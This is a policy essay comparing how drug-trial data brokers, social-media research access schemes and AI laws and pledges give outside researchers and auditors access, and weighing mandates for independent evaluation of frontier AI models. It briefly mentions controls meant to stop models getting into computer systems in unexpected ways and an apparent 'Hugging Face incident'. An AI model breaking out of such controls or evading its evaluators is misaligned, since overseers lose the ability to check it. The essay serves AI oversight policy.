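Johnson & Johnson can't block a request that Yale has approved. Bristol-Myers Squibb gave a committee at Duke the final decision on requests within the scope of its policy, according to *Lisocabtagene maraleucel in follicular lymphoma*, a report of one of its trials. Novo Nordisk's review board also decides without interference from the company. In 2014, Pfizer reviewed requests itself but let an independent panel overrule its refusals. *Obtaining and managing data sets for individual participant data meta-analysis* describes both companies' arrangements. At GSK, a researcher needs the independent panel's approval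 and then the company's, according to *Dostarlimab or pembrolizumab plus chemotherapy*, a report of one of its cancer trials.

| Platform | Who decides | Requests | Approved | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YODA, Johnson & Johnson data, August 2018 | Yale | 100 | 90 | 0 |
| ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com, April 2024 | Independent panel, after a first check for scope and conflicts | 757 | 484 | 117, including some told to resubmit |
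| Vivli, October 2026 | Depends on the company | 2,233 | 1,054 | 281 |

Yale approved the largest share, but the table doesn't prove that a veto causes refusals. The counts come from different years, and Yale asked for changes to 36 of its 100 proposals. Another panel might have refused some of those. The formal veto seems to have had little effect on ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com, where only two of the 757 proposals failed because of a conflict of interest or a competitive risk to the company.

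Researchers dropped many more requests than were refused. On the same site, 211 researchers withdrew or stopped replying. Vivli counts 865 withdrawals, three times its number of denials. Some researchers ran out of time or money, but researchers can also withdraw after a company tells them it can't supply what the project needs, so counting only refusals understates companies' influence.

Siebert and colleagues came close to directly comparing decision-makers by taking the same research plan to several of them. A journal had already reviewed and accepted the plan. YODA's reviewers approved it, and YODA supplied data from three trials. Pfizer, approached through Vivli, rejected it for insufficient scientific merit. The requests were for different trials, so this single case is telling but isn't an experiment.

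A company can also control access before anyone applies, by choosing which trials to list. Even at YODA, researchers asked about 207 unlisted trials and learned that 83 were unavailable. Some were still running or had finished less than 18 months before, some fell outside the agreed scope, and for 11 a partner company had not agreed to share. Siebert and colleagues received data for 16 percent of the trials they chose from all the main trials behind new approvals. For another project, they chose trials at random from three platforms' lists and received agreement for 90 percent. Whether a company has listed a trial seems to matter more than who reviews the request.

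Vivli at least makes refusals visible. Its *Reasons for Denial* lists the company, the project and the reason. According to one entry, Pfizer declined to share three studies for a project on predicting how children and adolescents respond to antidepressants, because the request was outside its policy.

### What carries over to AI

Johnson & Johnson let outsiders choose who got access to data from 270 trials, including trials of drugs it was still selling, which weakens the argument that no company could do this. As of August 2018, YODA knew of no researcher who had passed the data on. A frontier developer could copy the agreement, the secure platform and the public record of decisions with few changes. But it could also copy the less generous part of the arrangement and offer a broker only the models it doesn't mind outsiders studying. A broker's contract therefore needs to specify which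 models it covers, or a rule for choosing them, as well as who picks the researchers.

Drug tr data and AI models differ most in timing. Trial data are finished records, and by the time a researcher sees them, a regulator has usually approved the drug and patents generally stop rivals from copying it, whatever they learn. The median heart or diabetes trial on ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com had its data released 79 months after the study ended. A frontier model is most valuable to its developer, and most useful to a thief, in the months around its release, when outside research could also still change what the developer does. The developer might well have replaced the model after a wait of 253 days.

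Misusing an AI model also carries different risks from misusing trial data. Someone who misuses trial data might expose a patient or publish a bad analysis, and a company can reduce the first risk by removing names and dates. An AI developer can't remove a model's ability to write attack code in the same way, because the researcher may need to study that ability. An AI broker therefore has to know who is applying and couldn't rely on a blind review like Yale's. It could have one group judge the plan without names and another check the applicant, so that a critic's reputation wouldn't count against a good proposal.

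Drug companies also let outsiders re-examine evidence that regulators had already seen. They can't sell a drug without running trials, and the US regulator re-analyses the data itself. Laws and journals had already made companies register many of their trials, so outsiders often knew what to ask for. Zarin and Tse describe a pyramid with registration at the base, summary results in the middle and patient-level data at the top. They warn that data from one trial can mislead if the company withholds other trials of the same drug. AI has no comparable register of models and tests, so a researcher whom a broker admitted to one version of a model might never learn that the developer had tested four others. Such a register would make a broker's work more useful.

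A broker for frontier models would probably also get more applicants than the drug-data platforms did. YODA received 100 requests in almost four years, so it could approve nearly all of them. Vivli has received 2,233 since 2018, while Anthropic's small grant program sometimes gets thousands of applications in a week. Most of those applicants don't need deep access, but a broker would probably still have to turn away many good proposals, and its choices would attract the suspicion that YODA avoided by refusing nobody.

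Some of what AI developers hold does resemble trial data. Transcripts and scores from tests of older models are finished records, and models withdrawn from sale are too, more or less. An old model can still help a criminal, and its design may still interest a rival, but sharing it is less risky for the developer than sharing its newest model. A developer unsure about brokers could start by having one handle requests for these materials, much as Medtronic started with a single product.

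## Whether participation can stay voluntary

Medtronic was not obliged to keep sharing its data, and it stopped after four years. An AI developer that let a broker handle its old transcripts could stop just as easily, so a developer's decision to admit researchers this year is weak evidence that it will still admit them in five years.

### The argument that voluntary access decays

The pessimistic view has four premises. A company can withdraw access that it granted by choice. Access does the company more harm over time, because researchers who stay long enough eventually publish something damaging. Rivals that admit nobody avoid this harm and may gain customers or time. Public attention, which made access worth granting, fades. If all of this is true, the company will at some point be better off ending access, and will do so.

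An example with invented numbers shows how the premises combine. In the first year, a developer has 9 units of reason to continue giving access (6 from goodwill and 3 from avoiding the bad publicity of ending it) and 4 units of reason to stop (2 from staff time, 1 from unwelcome findings and 1 from the advantage to rivals that give researchers no access). Four years later, it has only 3 units of reason to continue (2 from goodwill and 1 from avoiding bad publicity) and 7 to stop (2 from staff time, 3 from findings and 2 from the rivals' advantage). A fine of more than 4 units for ending access would then be enough to make the developer continue.

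The argument predicts how participation will change but not when, and it could be wrong. A new incident could renew attention, or rivals could start admitting researchers too. The drug-trial platforms have lasted more than a decade, although the European rule that prompted many companies to join never took full effect.

### Social media after 2018

In April 2018, weeks after the public learned about Cambridge Analytica, Facebook agreed to Social Science One, a scheme designed by the political scientists Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford. A commission of academics would learn what data Facebook held and choose the topics, the Social Science Research Council would organise peer review of proposals, and charitable foundations would pay. Facebook could not veto papers. The scheme was close to the kind of broker that frontier developers have not used.

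The first teams won grants in April 2019, but that August the foundations threatened to pull out because Facebook still had not delivered the data it had promised. The main dataset, which covered about 38 million web links, arrived in February 2020 with random noise added to protect users' privacy. Outsiders had chosen the researchers, but Facebook had prepared the data, and it had left out about half of its American users, those whose political leanings it could not detect. Nobody caught the mistake for a year and a half, until Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino, noticed that the numbers did not match a report Facebook had published. Facebook admitted the error in September 2021.

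Researchers who collected data without Facebook's permission had even less security. At New York University, Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy ran a browser extension that copied the political ads Facebook showed to thousands of volunteers. Facebook told them to stop in October 2020 and disabled their accounts in August 2021, which also cut off their access to its official research tools. Edelson said Facebook disabled the accounts hours after she told the company that her team was studying disinformation about the January 6 attack on the US Capitol. Facebook cited its privacy order from the FTC. Two days later the acting head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the order allowed exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest.

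Facebook bought CrowdTangle, a tool that showed which public posts were getting the most reactions, in 2016. In 2020 a New York Times journalist used it to publish daily lists of the most popular links, and conservative commentators often topped them. Facebook's executives thought the lists were misleading, because a post can provoke many reactions without reaching many people. The company broke up the CrowdTangle team in 2021, stopped accepting new users in January 2022 and closed the tool on August 14, 2024, less than three months before the US presidential election. Many research and civil society groups had asked it to wait until after the election.

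Meta, formerly Facebook, opened the Meta Content Library as a replacement in November 2023. A data archive at the University of Michigan reviewed the applications, so academics could get access without Meta judging their proposals. But Meta still decided what the library contained and which kinds of organisation could apply. It excluded most commercial newsrooms, including the kind that had produced the embarrassing lists.

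Meta also worked with outside academics on studies of the 2020 election. Michael Wagner observed that project as an independent rapporteur. In his 2023 *Science* article, *Independence by Permission*, he judged the research rigorous but did not recommend the arrangement as a model.

These cases support two of the premises well. Facebook was able to withdraw access, and it did so after findings that hurt the company. Fading attention explains less, because Meta closed CrowdTangle in an election year, when many people were watching but had no power over the company.

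There is only weak evidence that companies gain an advantage by not participating when their rivals do. Twitter, now X, ended free access to its data in February 2023 and reportedly charged about $42,000 a month or more for its largest packages. X lost advertisers in the same period for unrelated reasons, so nobody can tell whether closing access helped or harmed it. Meta, at least, had no reason to fear that its main rivals would look more open than it did.

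A regulator had more success than the open letters. On April 30, 2024, the European Commission opened a case against Meta, partly because the company was closing CrowdTangle without an adequate replacement before the European elections that June. Meta then set up public dashboards that tracked election posts in each member state. No American authority had a power similar to the Commission's.

### Article 40 and its first results

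The Commission's power came from the EU's Digital Services Act. Article 40 of the Act gives researchers rights to data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Since August 2023, the largest platforms have had to let qualified researchers study data that is already public. Since October 29, 2025, researchers have also been able to request non-public data if they need it to study risks such as disinformation or harm to children.

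A researcher who wants private data applies to a national regulator called a digital services coordinator, which for many of the largest platforms is in Ireland. The coordinator checks that the applicant belongs to a research organisation, has no commercial interests in the work, discloses who is paying for it, can protect the data and will publish the results free of charge. It then sends the platform a binding request. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes and must propose an alternative. It can ask only if it does not have the data or if sharing them would endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. The coordinator decides, so it is in effect a broker that the platform did not choose and cannot dismiss.

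Most of the early results concern public data. In October 2025 the Commission provisionally found that Meta and TikTok had made this data too hard for researchers to get. That December it fined X €120 million for three breaches, including obstructing researchers. The case had taken almost two years. Private data will also take time, since a coordinator can spend 80 working days, or about four months, deciding on an application before the platform hears about it.

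A researcher who needed data quickly might have preferred CrowdTangle in 2020 to the legal right of access under Article 40 in 2026. But the legal right is more secure, because Meta cannot withdraw it as it could CrowdTangle.

### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

AI developers made their first joint promise about outside scrutiny in July 2023. Akin Gump's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments* (2023) lists seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, that committed to security testing partly by independent experts. Eight more companies joined that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple joined in July 2024. When the first seven companies signed on, O'Brien and Miller of the Associated Press reported that the commitments did not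 specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account.

Two years later, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) scored all 16 companies. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, but the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights was 17 percent. The researchers counted only what companies had disclosed, so some low scores may reflect secrecy rather than broken promises, especially on security. Even so, companies can easily drop a promise without anyone noticing if outsiders cannot check it.

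In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. President Trump scrapped the order on his first day back in office (CGTN, 2026), less than fifteen months later. Compulsory access can also end if it depends on one president's order.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Most of the leading Western developers did so, though xAI had only a draft by the deadline. The companies also agreed to explain "how, if at all" they involved outsiders in assessing risks, so a company could meet that commitment by saying it involved nobody.

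Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but didn't publish the model's safety documentation until weeks later. In August, 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google said it was keeping them, and no one was responsible for settling the dispute.

Outside access to frontier models became much deeper between 2023 and late 2026, whereas the argument predicts steady decay. The pattern is closer to a cycle in which developers make large promises when people are alarmed, as in September 2026, and become more cautious when they write the contracts. OpenAI, for example, went from employee-like access to four limited pilots in two months. But the embedded teams are too new to test the argument properly, since none has yet outlasted the public alarm that produced it.

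### The White House Accord

President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the latest pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on September 29, 2026. The companies agreed to set up strong internal controls, have an independent external auditor assess whether those controls work, and have a committee of the board review the auditors' reports. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reported that Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and that the companies were already taking or had previously promised several of its steps.

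The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each company agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31, 2026. Each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place by January 31, 2027, and will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by then. The controls are supposed to keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. This purpose suggests that the negotiators were thinking of the Hugging Face incident.

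These dates are an improvement on 2023 because anyone can check in January whether each company has named an auditor. But the accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish, and it specifies no penalty for a company that misses a deadline. The auditors will examine internal controls, so the accord doesn't help a university team that wants to study a model.

The deadline may change very little at Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic cited the accord when it announced METR's access in October, and OpenAI cited it for its November pilots. The accord could matter more at Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which have not announced embedded teams. It will have achieved something if it leads one of them to hire an auditor it would not otherwise have hired.

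The accord also shows the problem of rivals abstaining. *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reported that Microsoft and Amazon attended the signing but did not sign, though both had made the 2023 pledges. The article also reported that Zuckerberg proposed the idea to Trump at a state dinner and then drafted the text. A company that drafts its own commitments can leave out those it would find most burdensome, as the drug companies' trade bodies did in 2013 when they offered their own principles in place of a European rule.

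The administration has not ruled out making the accord's steps mandatory. The accord states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. For now, though, the vice president has praised working with AI companies over regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

### What the law compels

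No AI law in the table gives an independent researcher the right to study a frontier model.

| Law | Start date | Whom a developer must let in | What it must provide | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Enforceable since August 2, 2026 | Officials and experts they appoint | Access to the model, including source code if requested | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
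| California SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | Nobody | Published safety framework, transparency and incident reports | $1 million |
| New York RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Nobody | Much the same as in California | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 1, 2027; audits from January 1, 2028 | An auditor the developer hires | Materials the auditor reasonably needs | $1 million, then $3 million |

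The European power is the strongest. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate a model to check whether its developer is complying with the Act or to investigate risks on a European scale. The Office can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. Before a compliance check, it must ask the developer for information and find the answers insufficient, so the formal requests it sent in August 2026 could be a first step towards an evaluation. A separate regulation, in force since August 10, sets out how developers must provide access and how the Commission selects experts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

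The European Commission could give academics or a broker's researchers access by appointing them as experts, but they would then be working on the Commission's question and under its confidentiality rules. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice are asked to admit outside evaluators, but signing is voluntary.

California and New York require only disclosure. A large developer must describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and it could truthfully write that it hardly uses them. State officials receive reports about incidents and risks, but these laws do not entitle them to test the developer's models.

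Illinois went further in July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the first American law to require outside audits of frontier developers. OpenAI and Anthropic had supported the bill. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the law applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each year, these companies must hire an auditor with expertise in frontier AI safety. The company and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result.

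The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the Illinois law, including its own published safety framework. The auditor can see unredacted versions of everything the law requires the developer to publish. The developer can require the auditor to work on site and can restrict note-taking and copying. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Whether "materials" includes the model itself may depend on how well an auditor can argue that it needs to run tests.

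Other recent American measures require less of developers. California's SB 813 sets up a system of auditors but does not require anyone to hire one. An executive order that Trump signed in June 2026 created a government review of new frontier models, but developers can choose whether to take part.

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act could apply indirectly to some AI products. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly European users of ChatGPT's search feature in 2025, well above the threshold for a very large search engine. Researchers could ask under the article for data about that service's effects on Europeans. They would have a much weaker claim to a model's activations, and no claim to a model that OpenAI had not released.

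### Whether an evaluator that can be dismissed is a check

Four days after Amodei promised to embed evaluators, whom he compared to bank supervisors, SE Gyges argued bluntly against relying on such promises. Gyges answered that a bank cannot opt out of supervision, whereas Anthropic can remove METR whenever it likes. Gyges argued that METR's staff know this and have a reason to be agreeable, because they would otherwise lose their access.

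Gyges also questioned METR's finances, since the free model use it accepts from developers is worth a lot of money. METR's recent funding included $10 million from a RAND Corporation program, which had received money from Coefficient Giving, a charity whose main funders are investors in Anthropic. Gyges admitted having no proof that anyone intended the money for METR.

Events since then partly answer the charge of agreeableness, because METR published its November assessment and Anthropic did not expel it. Dismissing METR then would have looked terrible, so for now Anthropic cannot use that power without hurting its reputation. But when Anthropic dropped the planned check of how it divided its computing power, METR could only report this. An evaluator with revocable access can usefully inform the public, but it cannot make the developer produce a document or delay a release.

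A mandate would remove both the threat of dismissal and the advantage rivals gain by abstaining. In the earlier example, that advantage is 2 units, so requiring every developer to grant access would reduce the fine needed to keep the developer participating from more than 4 units to more than 2.

A mandate doesn't automatically fix the other half of Gyges's complaint. Illinois requires a developer to have an auditor but lets it choose the auditor and switch to another the next year, so the auditor also has a reason to please the developer.

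Gyges also mentioned that Anthropic could have signed an agreement giving an auditor enforceable powers, without any new law. For example, a three-year contract could let the company end the auditor's access early only for a security breach, with an arbitrator deciding whether one had occurred. Courts usually award damages for breach of contract rather than ordering continued access, so the contract would need to set in advance a large payment for breaking it. A developer that means to keep its promise would lose little by signing, though it would have to trust the arbitrator with sensitive decisions.

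### The case against a mandate

The most practical objection is that companies will do the minimum. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that the EU Code calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term. In Illinois, the easiest way for a developer to pass an audit is to publish a framework so vague that it is hard to violate. Apollo Research warns that without deeper access, evaluators may soon struggle to verify claims about loss of control, which could undermine the aims of the European, Californian and New York laws.

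A legal minimum could give developers an excuse to offer less than they now do voluntarily. According to the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo's agreement with OpenAI lets Apollo publish its own reports and bars OpenAI from asking for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Illinois has the developer publish the auditor's report, with redactions. A company that had to pay for an audit required by law might decide that it no longer needed Apollo. A legislature can reduce this risk by writing good terms from voluntary agreements into the law, but it has to know which terms are good, and the first embedded assessments have barely begun.

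Too few people can do the work. METR has about 35 employees by Gyges's count, roughly as many as the EU's evaluation unit had at the start. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that the Commission had been criticized within Europe for its slow enforcement of the Act and its limited resources. Latham & Watkins expect the Illinois requirements to shrink the pool of auditors, because accountants may lack AI expertise and AI researchers may lack audit experience or formal independence.

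Expertise can grow if someone pays for it. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in capacity for this work. A law would give other firms a reason to train people, because they could count on customers. But much of the early capacity will come from organisations with close ties to the companies they assess, and a mandate that starts too soon would make those organisations hard to replace.

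Laws also tend to require whatever practice is current when legislators write them. A law written in early 2025 would probably have required tests of finished models shortly before release, which would have come too late for the Hugging Face incident. The Illinois law handles this problem fairly well by leaving the details to practice. It requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices," according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. But Anthropic wrote in its Accenture announcement that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and auditors are harder to hold to account without settled standards.

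Finally, companies or the federal government could challenge a mandate in court. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to contest state AI laws. Companies might use arguments from two older cases. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that could have made cigarette companies' secret ingredients public, because it took their property without compensation. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), another appeals court blocked on free speech grounds parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they handled hate speech and misinformation.

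The Illinois law should be easier to defend against a trade-secret claim, because the auditor has to keep the company's secrets and the public sees only a redacted report. A law that gave hundreds of university researchers access would be harder to defend, unless it also bound them to confidentiality. Companies also have less reason to sue over rules they helped to shape. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that OpenAI has endorsed the states' shared framework as the basis for a national standard.

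### Designs between a pledge and a full mandate

Under a comply-or-explain rule, a company must either follow a standard or state publicly why it does not. Britain has used this approach for the governance of listed companies since the 1990s. California and New York come close to it by making developers describe their use of third parties. Such a rule gives a developer more reason to keep access open, because it could not end access without explaining why. If the rule added 2 units of reason to stay in the earlier example, the developer would have 5 units of reason to stay and 7 to leave, and would still leave. The rule works when investors or customers read the explanations and act on them. Otherwise, companies could repeat the same paragraph every year. Asking for numbers, such as how many qualified researchers applied and how many got access, would make such repetition harder.

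Making researcher access a condition of sale gives a developer a much stronger reason to keep participating. The EU already has a version of this, since the Commission can restrict a model's access to the European market, as Stan reported when the powers took effect. A developer that earns a fifth of its revenue in Europe would risk far more by refusing than the $3 million it might pay in Illinois, which is 0.015 percent of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion.

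Making outside access a condition of sale leaves two gaps. A company can decide not to sell, as Meta did in 2024 when it withheld a new model from the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation. A condition on each model sold also does not cover models that only the developer uses. A legislature could close the second gap by applying the condition to the company, so that it could not sell any model unless outsiders had also examined its internal ones. A government could also try the idea on a smaller scale by buying AI only from developers that give qualified researchers access.

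The third design requires a developer to use an intermediary but doesn't let it choose which one. The best evidence for this design comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which had to hire their own pollution auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, describes an experiment with 473 plants. Half kept hiring their own auditors. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment.

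A frontier developer would lose more under this design than a factory does. It could no longer limit the harm from unwelcome findings by picking a lenient assessor, and it would have to show secrets to people it had not selected. But readers would have less reason to discount a favourable report. If the harm from findings rose from 3 units to 5, and goodwill rose from 2 to 3, the developer's reasons to leave would outweigh its reasons to stay by 5 units instead of 4. Developers would therefore rarely volunteer for this design, and a law that required it would need a stronger penalty than one that let developers choose their assessors.

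| Design | Effect on the cost of refusing | What the developer still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Comply or explain | Small, and depends on readers | Whether to grant access, to whom and how deep |
| Condition of sale | Large where the market is large | Who gets in, unless the law names someone |
| Intermediary it may not choose | None without a separate penalty | Its security rules and perhaps the depth of access |

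A legal duty to grant access can be combined with an independent intermediary. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act does this for social media. The platform does not choose the coordinator who vets researchers, and it can be fined up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover if it refuses access. An AI version would need a stricter check on applicants, because they could misuse a model in ways that they could not misuse old posts. Developers would also need a way to object to a particular applicant on security grounds, with someone else deciding whether the objection is sound.

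Random assignment would be hard at first, because choosing at random among three qualified assessors is not much different from letting the developer choose. Illinois has some time to enlarge the pool, since its first audits are due in 2028. The state could start by accrediting auditors and letting each developer reject one candidate from a short list, with its reasons on record. That would require amending the law, which currently lets the audited company choose its auditor.
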